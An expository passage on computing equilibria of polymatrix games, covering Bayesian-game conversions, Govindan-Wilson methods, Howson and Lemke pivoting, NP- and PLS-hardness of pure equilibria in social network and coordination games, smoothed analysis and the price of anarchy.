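We can now solve a four-player game without thinking about beliefs. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, sociable Ann and sociable Bob choose the same café, say 0, because each cares most about matching the other. The two solitary types choose different cafés because each cares most about avoiding the other. If solitary Ann chooses 1, solitary Bob chooses 0. In the original game, this means Bob goes to café 0 in either mood, while Ann goes there only when she is sociable. Solitary Bob earns 3/4 this way and would earn only 1/4 by switching.

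Another version of the conversion multiplies both payoffs on an edge by the joint probability of the two types. This scales all of a type's payoffs by that type's probability, so the exact equilibria stay the same. It also turns a zero-sum Bayesian game into a polymatrix game with zero-sum edges, which the conditional probabilities generally do not. But it shrinks the regrets of rare types. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a type with probability 0.01 could choose its worst action and still have a regret of at most 0.01. Deligkas and colleagues use conditional probabilities and put every type's expected payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, so that ε means the same for all types. Their approximation algorithm for polymatrix games, described in a later section, then gives the same guarantee for two-player Bayesian games.

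The conversion also works in reverse for any polymatrix game whose players form two groups with edges only between the groups. Each group becomes the set of types of one player, and the two types are drawn independently, with each type in a group equally likely. Each original player's partial payoffs are multiplied by the number of players in the other group, which cancels the effect of averaging over the opponent's types. If players in the same group have different numbers of actions, duplicate actions can make up the difference.

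With three original players, a type's payoff generally depends on how the other two players' actions combine, so the new game is not polymatrix. The conversion still works if the original game is polymatrix for every combination of types.

### Solving a general game through a sequence of polymatrix games

The economists Govindan and Wilson developed two ways of using polymatrix games to solve games that have no exact pairwise form. The first, iterated polymatrix approximation, starts from a guess at an equilibrium and fits a polymatrix game to the original game at that strategy profile. Solving the fitted game then helps improve the guess.

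In the fit that Blum and colleagues describe, the partial payoff $a^{ij}(s_i, s_j)$ is what player $i$ would expect to earn in the original game if $i$ played $s_i$, $j$ played $s_j$, and everyone else followed the current mixed profile $x$. If $j$ also follows $x$, the average of this partial payoff is $i$'s expected payoff from $s_i$ in the original game. Player $i$ has $n-1$ opponents, so when they all follow $x$, each of $i$'s actions earns exactly $n-1$ times as much in the fitted game as in the original. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so $x$ is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the fitted one.

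Away from $x$, the two games can differ. Take the veto game from the previous section, where all three players earn 1 if everyone agrees, and suppose that agreeing costs each player 0.1. The game has an equilibrium in which each player agrees with probability $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, because the other two then both agree with probability 0.1, and the expected gain from agreeing just covers the cost. If we fit a polymatrix game at a profile where everyone agrees with probability $q$, agreeing earns

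$$q \times (\text{number of other players who agree}) - 0.2.$$

In the fitted game, players are indifferent when everyone agrees with probability $0.1/q$. Fitting at $q = 0.5$ gives 0.2, and fitting again at 0.2 gives 0.5, so a procedure that always jumped to this solution would alternate between the two. Moving halfway to the solution each time gives 0.35, then 0.318, then 0.3162. Each fitted game also has equilibria in which everyone agrees or nobody does, so the result depends on which equilibrium the solver returns.

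Govindan and Wilson's procedure uses the last two rounds to estimate how the fitted game's solution changes with the guess, and adjusts the guess accordingly instead of moving straight to the solution. It stops when the guess and the solution are close enough, which gives an approximate equilibrium. Blum and colleagues note that the procedure may never converge, although in practice it quickly gets near a good solution. They use its result as the starting point for a slower "continuation" method, which changes the payoffs to make a known profile an exact equilibrium, then gradually undoes the change while tracking the equilibrium. In their experiments, the polymatrix start substantially reduced the total running time.

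Fitting the partial payoffs can take a lot of computation because it means averaging over everything the other players might do. For a general payoff table, the computation grows exponentially with the number of players. In a graphical game, it grows exponentially only with the number of neighbours a player has, because nobody else affects that player's payoff.

The method also finds few of a game's equilibria. *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* (Turocy, 2016) tests it on a game with three players, two actions each and nine equilibria. The game is far from pairwise, since one of player 1's cross-differences is 12 although that player never earns more than 9. The polymatrix method found one equilibrium, while Govindan and Wilson's "global Newton" method, which follows a path through altered versions of the game, found seven. According to *gambit-ipa*, the Gambit Project's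 documentation for the program Turocy used, each starting profile leads to at most one equilibrium, but different profiles may lead to different ones.

### Adding a coordinator

Govindan and Wilson's second method builds a single, much larger polymatrix game by adding a player called the coordinator. Each of the coordinator's actions proposes a profile of mixed strategies for the original players, taken from a finite grid. An original player earns what their action would earn in the original game if everyone else followed the proposal. In the veto game, A's payoff from agreeing is $y_B y_C - 0.1$ when the coordinator proposes that B and C agree with probabilities $y_B$ and $y_C$. This payoff fits the pairwise form because the coordinator's single action determines the product $y_B y_C$. It would not fit if the product came from two players' separate choices. The interaction graph is a star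 with the coordinator at the center.

The coordinator should earn most by proposing what the players actually do. One pairwise payoff that achieves this gives the coordinator

$$2\,y_i(s_i) - \sum_{b} y_i(b)^2$$

from each player $i$, where $y_i(b)$ is the probability that the proposal assigns to $i$'s action $b$. If player $i$ uses the mixed strategy $x_i$, the expected value is minus the squared distance between $x_i$ and $y_i$, plus a term that the coordinator cannot affect. The coordinator therefore chooses the proposals closest to the players' strategies. In equilibrium, the players are responding to proposals close to their own behaviour, so their strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the original game. A finer grid makes the approximation better.

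Suppose the grid for the veto game uses steps of 0.1, which leaves out the exact solution of 0.316. In one equilibrium of the enlarged game, every player agrees with probability 0.35, halfway between the grid points 0.3 and 0.4. The coordinator proposes 0.3 for everyone with probability 6/7 and 0.4 for everyone with probability 1/7. The average of $y_B y_C$ is then $(6 \times 0.09 + 0.16)/7 = 0.1$, so the players are indifferent between agreeing and not agreeing. In the original game, however, agreeing earns $0.35^2 - 0.1 = 0.0225$ at this profile. Each player forgoes this gain with probability 0.65, so the regret is about 0.015, where payoffs span a range of length 1.

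Unlike the first method, this one needs no sequence of guesses, because any equilibrium of the enlarged game gives an approximate equilibrium of the original. But Deligkas and colleagues point out that the reduction does not run in polynomial time. With ten players, two actions each and steps of 0.1, the coordinator has $11^{10}$ (about 26 billion) possible proposals, while the ten payoff tables of the original game have only 10,240 entries in total.

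## Does an equilibrium always exist, and how is an exact one computed?

An equilibrium always exists if the players may randomise, because Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. But his proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which gives no practical way to find the equilibrium. The pairwise form makes the equilibrium conditions almost entirely linear, so a computer can solve them exactly, in fractions.

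### The equilibrium conditions

Let $x_i(s_i)$ be the probability that player $i$ plays action $s_i$, and let $u_i$ be one further unknown for each player. Define the shortfall of an action as the difference between $u_i$ and what the action earns in expectation:

$$r_i(s_i) = u_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{s_j} a^{ij}(s_i, s_j)\, x_j(s_j).$$

The probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when some choice of the numbers $u_i$ satisfies, for every player and action,

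$$x_i(s_i) \ge 0, \qquad r_i(s_i) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s_i} x_i(s_i) = 1, \qquad x_i(s_i)\, r_i(s_i) = 0.$$

The last condition requires each action to be either unused or optimal. Every player uses at least one action, and that action has zero shortfall, so it earns exactly $u_i$. No action earns more, because shortfalls are never negative. Therefore $u_i$ is player $i$'s equilibrium payoff.

Each shortfall is linear in the unknowns because payoffs add up over pairs.

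This is a linear complementarity problem. Its variables are non-negative and come in pairs, and its constraints are linear except for the requirement that at least one member of each pair be zero. Here each pair is an action's probability and shortfall. Janovskaja was the first to compute equilibria of polymatrix games this way, according to *Enumeration of All the Extreme Equilibria in Game Theory* (Audet, Belhaiza and Hansen, 2006).

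### Why there is always an equilibrium in fractions

Once we choose, for each action, whether its probability or its shortfall is zero, the remaining conditions are linear equations and inequalities. Their solutions form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, which may be a single point or empty. There are finitely many ways to make these choices, so the set of all equilibria is a finite union of polytopes. Belhaiza (2014), in *On Perfect Nash Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, credits this result to Quintas's *A Note on Polymatrix Games* (1989).

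In the running example, the union has five pieces. Writing $(a, b, c)$ for the probabilities that A, B and C play 1, they are:

- the segment from $(0,0,0)$ to $(0,0,1)$, where A and B play 0 and C does anything
- the segment from $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, where A and B play 1 and C does anything
- the single points $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, 0)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34, 1)$.

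Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one of the polytopes is not empty, and a non-empty polytope has a corner. Each corner is the only solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients are payoffs, zeros and ones. If the payoffs are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), the corner's coordinates are too. The number of digits in those fractions grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so a computer can write the equilibrium down and check it.

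General games with three players offer no such guarantee. Suppose action 0 always earns nothing, and action 1 earns the players these expected amounts:

$$\text{A: } 3b - 1 - c, \qquad \text{B: } 1 + c - 3a, \qquad \text{C: } 2 - 9ab.$$

This game shows that one product term in one player's payoff can make every exact equilibrium irrational, even when all the payoffs are whole numbers. Only C's payoff contains such a term. Whatever C does, A prefers action 1 when B plays it, and B prefers action 1 when A does not, so both must randomise, with $a = b = (1+c)/3$. C's expected payoff from action 1 is then $2 - (1+c)^2$, which is positive at $c = 0$ and negative at $c = 1$. C must therefore randomise too, and the only equilibrium has $c = \sqrt2 - 1$ and $a = b = \sqrt2/3$.

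The same reasoning gives a crude algorithm for polymatrix games, which tries every combination of used actions and solves the linear constraints for each. Ten players with two actions each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred players have about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Pivoting methods avoid this search by moving from one corner to a neighbouring one along a path that must end at an equilibrium.

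### Howson's proof

Howson used such paths to prove, without relying on Nash's theorem, that an equilibrium exists. The method starts each player at some action and releases the players one at a time. A released player must satisfy the equilibrium conditions, while the others stay at their starting actions.

If a newly released player's starting action is already a best response, the method moves straight to the next player. Otherwise, one condition fails because the player uses the starting action even though it has a positive shortfall. The method then changes the released players' probabilities, while keeping all their other conditions satisfied, until either the probability or the shortfall of that starting action reaches zero.

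Take a new game in which three players chase one another:

- A earns 2 if A and B both play 0, and 1 if both play 1.
- B earns 1 for matching C.
- C earns 1 for playing 1 when A plays 0, and 3 for playing 0 when A plays 1.

All players start at action 0. A does best by playing 0 because B plays 0, and B does best by playing 0 because C plays 0. But C would earn 1 by switching, so C's action 0 is in use with a shortfall of 1. Three steps lead from here to an equilibrium.

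| Step | What rises from zero | What reaches zero first | New $(a, b, c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C's probability of 1 | Shortfall of B's action 1, which is $1 - 2c$ | $(0, 0, \tfrac12)$ |
| 2 | B's probability of 1 | Shortfall of A's action 1, which is $2 - 3b$ | $(0, \tfrac23, \tfrac12)$ |
| 3 | A's probability of 1 | Shortfall of C's action 0, which is $1 - 4a$ | $(\tfrac14, \tfrac23, \tfrac12)$ |

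In step 1, C moves probability to action 1 until B is indifferent between its actions. If $c$ rose any further, B would be playing action 0 when it was not optimal, so $c$ stays at 1/2 and B starts to randomise. Step 3 ends when C's starting action becomes optimal, which satisfies the last unmet condition.

Each step is a pivot. One variable rises from zero, and the others adjust linearly to keep the equations true, until one of them reaches zero. Under the pivot rule, that variable's partner rises next. For example, when the shortfall of B's action 1 reached zero, that action's probability rose next.

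### Why the path ends

At each corner along the path, exactly one pair has both its probability and its shortfall at zero. The path can leave the corner by increasing either one, and one of these two exits leads back the way it came. The starting corner has only one exit.

Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, compare this to a haunted house whose rooms have at most two doors each. A visitor flees from room to room, never leaving by the door they came in through. They can't enter any room twice, because the first room they returned to would need another door. The house has finitely many rooms, so the visitor must eventually reach one with no second door. For two-player games without ties, the same argument shows that the number of equilibria is odd, since the dead ends come in pairs and all of them except the artificial starting point are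 equilibria.

With more than two players, a dead end may not be an equilibrium for all the released players. The newest player may have moved all probability back to the starting action, leaving only the earlier players in equilibrium. Howson's method then goes back one stage and continues the previous player's path from there. The paths from the different stages join into one long path, and the argument about doors applies to that whole path.

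If two variables reach zero together, a careless choice between them could make the method repeat the same steps forever. QuantEcon's Python implementation of Howson's method breaks ties with a lexicographic rule, which has the same effect as changing the numbers by tiny amounts so that no ties occur. Its documentation gives the example of matching pennies, a two-player game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. The program solves it in four pivots. The three-player chase takes six by the same count, which includes a pivot for finding the initial value of each player's $u_i$.

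### Lemke's algorithm

Lemke's algorithm releases all the players at once and needs no backtracking. It works on linear complementarity problems in the standard form

$$w = q + Mz, \qquad w \ge 0, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad w^{\mathsf T} z = 0,$$

where $q$ and $M$ are known and each entry of $w$ is the partner of the corresponding entry of $z$. To put a polymatrix game in this form, choose a number $K$ larger than every partial payoff and replace each payoff $a^{ij}$ with the cost $K - a^{ij}$. Arrange the costs in a large matrix $C$, and fill the diagonal blocks, where each player would face themselves, with $K$. This adds the same amount to the cost of all of a player's actions, so it doesn't affect their choice. Then set

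$$M = \begin{pmatrix} C & -E^{\mathsf T} \\ E & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -\mathbf{1} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $x$ lists all the probabilities, $v$ lists each player's lowest expected cost, and $E$ adds up each player's probabilities. The upper part of $w$ contains the shortfalls. The lower part contains each player's total probability minus 1, which is zero in any solution because all the costs are positive.

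Setting $z = 0$ would satisfy everything except $w \ge 0$, since the lower part of $w$ would be $-1$. Lemke's algorithm therefore adds an artificial variable $z_0$, multiplied by a vector $d$ of positive numbers:

$$w = q + Mz + d z_0.$$

If $z_0$ is large enough, $z = 0$ is allowed. The algorithm lowers $z_0$ until an entry of $w$ reaches zero, then follows the same pivot rule as before. It solves the original problem when $z_0$ reaches zero.

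For some matrices, the path runs off to infinity without reaching a solution. Miller and Zucker's *Copositive-plus Lemke algorithm solves polymatrix games* (1991) ruled this out for polymatrix games by using a matrix that is copositive-plus. A matrix $M$ is copositive-plus if, for every $z \ge 0$, $z^{\mathsf T} M z$ is never negative, and $(M + M^{\mathsf T})z = 0$ whenever it is zero. For the matrix above, the two terms with $E$ cancel, which leaves $z^{\mathsf T} M z = x^{\mathsf T} C x$. Since every entry of $C$ is positive, this is never negative and is zero only if $x = 0$, in which case $(M + M^{\mathsf T})z = 0$ too. For copositive-plus matrices, Lemke's algorithm fails only if no $z \ge 0$ makes $w \ge 0$. In a polymatrix game, any mixed strategies together with $v = 0$ make $w \ge 0$, so the algorithm always succeeds.

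The artificial variable $z_0$ can also have a meaning within the game. In *Games, Fair and Square*, Anand Kumar (2026) shows in joint work with Bernhard von Stengel that a suitable choice of $d$ turns Lemke's algorithm into the linear tracing procedure. The players start with a prior, a guess about how everyone will play. Each player responds to a blend of the prior, with weight $t$, and the others' actual strategies, with weight $1 - t$. The weight $t$ corresponds to $z_0$, and the players are in equilibrium when it reaches zero.

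Suppose the prior in the three-player chase is that everyone plays 0. At $t = 1$, A and B respond with 0 and C responds with 1.

| Step | What changes | Why the step ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t$ falls from 1 to 1/2 | B becomes indifferent |
| 2 | $b$ rises from 0 to 1 | B no longer uses action 0 |
| 3 | $t$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3 | A becomes indifferent |
| 4 | $a$ rises from 0 to 3/8 | C becomes indifferent |
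| 5 | $c$ falls from 1 to 3/4 | B becomes indifferent again |
| 6 | $t$ falls from 1/3 to 0, while $(a, b, c)$ moves from $(\tfrac38, 1, \tfrac34)$ to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac23, \tfrac12)$ | The prior has no weight left |

In step 1, for instance, B thinks that C plays action 1 with probability $1 - t$, so B is indifferent at $t = 1/2$. The path reaches the game's only equilibrium, as Howson's method does, but less directly, because B moves entirely to action 1 in step 2 and partly back to action 0 in step 6.

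### How long the path can be

The argument about doors guarantees that a path ends, but not that it ends soon. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and a path may visit a large share of them. Savani and von Stengel's *Unit Vector Games* (2015) describes two constructions with such long paths. In 1994, Morris found a family of polytopes on which every Lemke path is exponentially long. In 2006, Savani and von Stengel built two-player games that are hard for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, the pivoting method that Howson later extended to polymatrix games. Every two-player game is polymatrix, so the worst case for polymatrix games is at least as bad. Finding an equilibrium of a polymatrix game is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, as a later section explains.

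Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Miller and Zucker (1992), in *Efficient Simplex-like Methods for Equilibria of Nonsymmetric Analog Networks*, compare pivoting on polymatrix games to the simplex method for linear programming, which also has exponential worst cases but is usually fast. They expect running times to grow as a low power of the input size in nearly all practical cases.

Few people had measured how the algorithms perform in practice when Deligkas, Fearnley, Igwe and Savani published *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2016). They compared Lemke's algorithm with a descent method, which gradually reduces the players' regrets and stops at an approximate equilibrium, on games from a range of applications. Lemke's algorithm found exact equilibria of fairly large games in a reasonable time. The descent method could handle much larger games, and its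 approximations were good. Lemke's algorithm was at some disadvantage because it used exact integer arithmetic, in which the numbers get longer as the pivots accumulate. Rounding would be faster, but it could make the wrong variable seem to reach zero first and send the algorithm down the wrong path.

Success can depend heavily on the choice of solver. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) includes results for six general-purpose solvers from the Gambit software on polymatrix games. None took more than about 0.3 seconds, but three left at least half of the games unsolved, while the other three failed on 1% or fewer. These solvers are designed for arbitrary games, so their failures are weak evidence about how well Lemke's algorithm works.

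### Finding more than one equilibrium

A pivoting method returns one equilibrium per run, and which one depends on the starting point. Anand Kumar tested the tracing version of Lemke's algorithm on a two-player game with six actions each. A hundred random priors led to only seven different equilibria. Using the equilibria already found as new priors brought the total to 75. Equilibria without randomisation were easy to find from random priors, but starting from them rarely led to new ones. Those in which the players used all their actions were harder to find but led to many others.

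A different method, by Audet and colleagues, is guaranteed to find every vertex of the equilibrium set. It gives each action a variable whose value is either 0, which requires the action to be optimal, or 1, which requires it to be unused. An integer programming solver then searches the combinations of values, discarding whole groups at once when the linear constraints have no solution.

They tested the method on random three-player games, ten for each size and type, after removing actions that were always worse than some alternative. With three actions per player and payoff tables without zeros, it took 0.06 seconds and found 2.6 corners on average. With 13 actions, it took about an hour and found 138. When only 12% of the payoffs were non-zero, the games with 13 actions took about five hours on average and had roughly 2,500 corners. Today's computers are much faster, but the running time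 grew exponentially with the number of actions, so they let the method handle only a few more actions per player.

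## When is there an equilibrium without randomisation?

In a pure equilibrium, every player settles on a single action. Some polymatrix games have none. For example, everyone randomises in the only equilibrium of the three-player chase in the previous section. Simon and Apt's social network games show that a pure equilibrium can be missing even when players gain only from making the same choice as others.

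### A triangle that never settles

In a social network game, adopting a product earns the total weight of the influencers who share it minus a threshold, and adopting nothing earns 0. Simon and Apt place three agents in a ring, where agent 1 influences agent 2, agent 2 influences agent 3, and agent 3 influences agent 1, each with weight $w_2$. Each agent also has a source, a consumer whom nobody influences and who always adopts the only product on their list. A source influences its agent with a smaller weight $w_1$. Every threshold is $\theta$, with $\theta < w_1 < w_2$. The agents have these options:

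- Agent 1 can share $t_1$ with its source or $t_2$ with agent 3.
- Agent 2 can share $t_3$ with its source or $t_1$ with agent 1.
- Agent 3 can share $t_2$ with its source or $t_3$ with agent 2.

When $w_1 = 0.4$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.3$, an agent always earns 0.1 from the source's product. It earns 0.2 from the other product if its influencer in the ring has also adopted it, and −0.3 otherwise. Adopting the source's product always earns more than adopting nothing, so only the eight profiles in which every agent adopts a product could be equilibria. In each of them, at least one agent gains by switching.

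| Profile (1, 2, 3) | Profitable switch | Payoff before and after |
|---|---|---|
| $(t_1, t_1, t_2)$ | Agent 1 to $t_2$ | 0.1, 0.2 |
| $(t_2, t_1, t_2)$ | Agent 2 to $t_3$ | −0.3, 0.1 |
| $(t_2, t_3, t_2)$ | Agent 3 to $t_3$ | 0.1, 0.2 |
| $(t_2, t_3, t_3)$ | Agent 1 to $t_1$ | −0.3, 0.1 |
| $(t_1, t_3, t_3)$ | Agent 2 to $t_1$ | 0.1, 0.2 |
| $(t_1, t_1, t_3)$ | Agent 3 to $t_2$ | −0.3, 0.1 |
| $(t_1, t_3, t_2)$ | Agent 3 to $t_3$ | 0.1, 0.2 |
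| $(t_2, t_1, t_3)$ | Agent 2 to $t_3$ | −0.3, 0.1 |

The first six rows form a loop, in which each switch produces the profile in the next row and the sixth switch leads back to the first row. The last two profiles lead into the loop.

This game has no equilibrium without randomisation. Each agent does best to copy its influencer in the ring if the influencer is following the influencer's own source, and to follow its own source if the influencer is copying someone else. Copiers and source-followers would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three agents. In the only equilibrium, each agent adopts its source's product with probability $w_1/w_2 = 0.8$ and the other product with probability 0.2.

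### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Checking whether a given profile is a pure equilibrium is easy, because each player has only a few possible switches. Finding out whether one exists is much harder. Simon and Apt prove this with a reduction from PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of positive numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. PARTITION is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows such an algorithm.

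Scale the numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ so that they add up to 1. The reduction turns them into a network as follows:

1. Create a source for each number $a_i$, which can adopt either $t_1$ or $t_1'$.
2. Add an agent $a$ who can adopt only $t_1$ and an agent $b$ who can adopt only $t_1'$. Source $i$ influences both with weight $a_i$, and both have a threshold of 1/2.
3. Take two copies of the triangle. In one, let $a$ replace the source of $t_1$. In the other, rename $t_1$ as $t_1'$ and let $b$ replace its source.

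If $a$ adopts $t_1$, the first triangle has no stable outcome. If $a$ adopts nothing, the triangle is stable when agents 2 and 3 adopt $t_3$ and agent 1 adopts nothing. The same applies to $b$ and the second triangle. A pure equilibrium therefore requires both $a$ and $b$ to adopt nothing, and each will do so only if the sources of its product have a total weight of at most 1/2. Since the two totals sum to 1, both must be exactly 1/2, so the sources' choices solve the PARTITION problem. Conversely, any equal split gives an equilibrium, because $a$ and $b$ would then earn exactly 0 by adopting.

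The game has a pure equilibrium with the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, but not with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, because one product then always gets at least 0.6. Social network games are polymatrix games, so deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is also NP-complete.

PARTITION is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so this proof leaves open whether games with small whole-number payoffs are easy. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) rules that out. It studies similar games in which players cannot abstain, and proves that deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists remains NP-complete when every influence has weight 1.

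### Networks for which the question is easier

If influence never runs in a circle, a pure equilibrium always exists. To find one, we let each agent choose a best response once all its influencers have chosen, starting with the sources. No later choice affects an agent who has already chosen, so nobody wants to switch. Simon and Apt prove that even in this case, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts something.

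If there are no sources, "nobody adopts anything" is an equilibrium, because a lone adopter would incur the threshold and gain nothing. A test for other equilibria considers one product at a time. It starts with all the agents who can adopt the product and repeatedly removes anyone whose influencers in the group have a total weight below the threshold. If any agents remain when the removals stop, there is an equilibrium in which they adopt the product and everyone else adopts nothing. If no agents remain for any product, the only equilibrium is the one without adoption. The test takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per product. It is faster for a single ring, because in equilibrium either everyone adopts the same product or nobody adopts anything.

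The triangle example also depends on having three products. Simon and Apt prove that a pure equilibrium exists whenever there are two products such that every source can adopt at least one of them, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it.

Apt, Simon and Wojtczak allow players a fixed bonus for choosing a particular action, which has the same effect as a source. In a ring where at most two players have bonuses, a pure equilibrium always exists, and players can reach one from any starting profile in at most $3n$ switches, made in a suitable order. The triangle has three players with such bonuses, one more than this result allows.

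### When both players on every edge earn the same

Each agent in the triangle influences only the next one, so its switch can lower the next agent's payoff without lowering its own. This cannot happen on a coordination edge, where both players receive the same partial payoff. Players on a coordination edge may both prefer to differ, as A and C do in the example with A, B and C, where each earns 1 from their edge when their choices differ.

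Suppose all edges are coordination edges, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of the edge payoffs, counting each edge once. If player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, only the edges at $i$ change, and $i$ receives the full payoff of each:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi(s_i', s_{-i}) - \Phi(s_i, s_{-i}) &= \sum_{j \ne i} a^{ij}(s_i', s_j) - \sum_{j \ne i} a^{ij}(s_i, s_j) \\
&= p_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - p_i(s_i, s_{-i}).
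\end{aligned}$$

When only one player switches strategy, that player's gain therefore equals the rise in $\Phi$. Game theorists call such a function an exact potential, and Cai and Daskalakis use this one for polymatrix games.

A pure equilibrium therefore always exists. If players start from any profile and switch strategies one at a time, each only when they gain, the potential rises with every switch, so no profile can occur twice. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it stops only when no player can gain by switching.

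In the A-B-C example, $\Phi$ is 3 at (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), 2 at (0,1,1) and 0 at (0,1,0). If A switches first from (0,1,0), A gains 3 and $\Phi$ rises to 3. If C switches first, $\Phi$ rises to 2, and a switch by A or B then raises it to 3. Either way, the players reach an equilibrium after at most two switches.

*Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2015) also allows players to have preferences over their own actions, such as a favourite phone provider. Adding each player's preference term to $\Phi$ once keeps it an exact potential. The argument fails if the game has a zero-sum edge, on which one player's gain is the other's loss. A later section covers games with both coordination and zero-sum edges.

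### How long improvement can take

If all payoffs are small whole numbers, the players soon run out of improving switches, because each switch raises $\Phi$ by at least 1. Suppose 20 players each earn 1 for every other player who makes the same choice. Then $\Phi$ counts the matching pairs, of which there are at most 190, so the players can make at most 190 improving switches. But a 50-digit payoff takes little memory to store, and with payoffs that large, $\Phi$ could rise in an enormous number of small steps.

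The class PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems of this kind. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced it in 1988, according to *Compensation Design* (2026). In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbouring solutions, and an efficient algorithm can find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a local optimum, a solution with no better neighbour. One always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one for every PLS problem. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PLS.

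Local maximum cut is a PLS-complete problem that can be written as a polymatrix game. Given a graph with weighted edges, the task is to divide the nodes into two sides so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. In the corresponding game, each node is a player who chooses a side, and two neighbours each earn the weight of their edge if they choose different sides. The potential equals the weight of the cut, so the pure equilibria are exactly the locally maximal cuts. Cai and Daskalakis use this link to prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when all edges are coordination edges.

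The number of neighbours each player has affects how hard it is to find a pure equilibrium. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (2022) credits Elsässer and Tscheuschner with a proof that the problem is still PLS-complete for the cut game when each player has at most five neighbours. Poljak found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1995 for graphs in which every player has exactly three.

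PLS-completeness doesn't rule out a fast algorithm, but step-by-step improvement can provably be slow. As *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) recounts, Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that some cut games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improving switches is exponentially long, regardless of who moves next. The 2026 paper adds that this can happen even when the interaction graph is a path, if each player has five actions.

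Yet an equilibrium on a path is easy to compute. An algorithm can move along the path and record, for each action of the current player, the highest total edge payoff so far. It can then trace back a profile that maximises $\Phi$, and any such profile is an equilibrium. Players who only react to their neighbours might need exponentially many switches to reach one.

Players can avoid the delay by ignoring small gains. Cai and Daskalakis let players switch only if they gain at least $\varepsilon$. If each player has at most $d$ neighbours and partial payoffs lie between $-u$ and $u$, the potential can rise by at most $ndu$. After at most $ndu/\varepsilon$ switches, nobody can gain $\varepsilon$ or more by switching. With 100 players, ten neighbours each, $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is at most 100,000 switches.

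### Typical games

The slow examples depend on carefully chosen payoffs. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain the speed of the simplex method, tests how fragile such examples are. An adversary chooses the worst possible game, and then random noise changes the payoffs slightly. The results depend on $\phi$, the highest probability density that the noise allows, which is larger when there is less noise.

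Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, apply this to games with $n$ players, $k$ actions each and only coordination edges. If every pair of players shares an edge with noisy payoffs, then with high probability any sequence of improving switches ends within $(nk\phi)^{O(k)}$ steps, which is polynomial when $k$ is fixed. On an arbitrary graph the bound is $\phi \cdot (nk)^{O(k \log(nk))}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

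The proof shows that, with high probability, every sufficiently long series of improving switches includes a switch that raises $\Phi$ by a substantial amount. Since $\Phi$ has a limited range, there cannot be many such series. The proof is difficult because it must cover a very large number of possible series at once, even if an adversary decides who moves next.

For sparse graphs, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives a better bound on the expected running time:

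$$O\big(k^{4\Delta + 6}\, n\, m^2\, \phi\big),$$

where $m$ here is the number of edges and $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. This is polynomial if $k$ and $\Delta$ are fixed, but the constant can be large. With two actions and at most three neighbours, the first factor is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. These are upper bounds, and Boodaghians and colleagues note that local search tends to be fast in experiments.

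### How good pure equilibria are for the group

The price of anarchy is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. Both can be arbitrarily high in social network games, as Simon and Apt show with two agents who influence each other. If both adopt $t_1$, each earns 0.01. If both adopt $t_2$, agent 1 loses 0.01 and agent 2 earns 0.99, for a total of 0.98. Agent 1 would rather adopt nothing than $t_2$, so the best pure equilibrium is for both to adopt $t_1$, for a total of 0.02. The price of stability is therefore 49, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number raises it without limit. The price of anarchy is infinite because adopting nothing is also an equilibrium, with a total of 0.

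If all edges are coordination edges and players have no separate preferences, the total payoff is $2\Phi$. The profile with the highest total payoff therefore also maximises $\Phi$ and is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. But players may end up in a bad equilibrium. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that works on any graph. Each player can choose a common colour or a private colour that nobody else has, and earns 1 for each neighbour with the same colour. If everyone chooses their private colour, they all earn 0, and nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone chose the common colour, each player would earn the highest payoff possible, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

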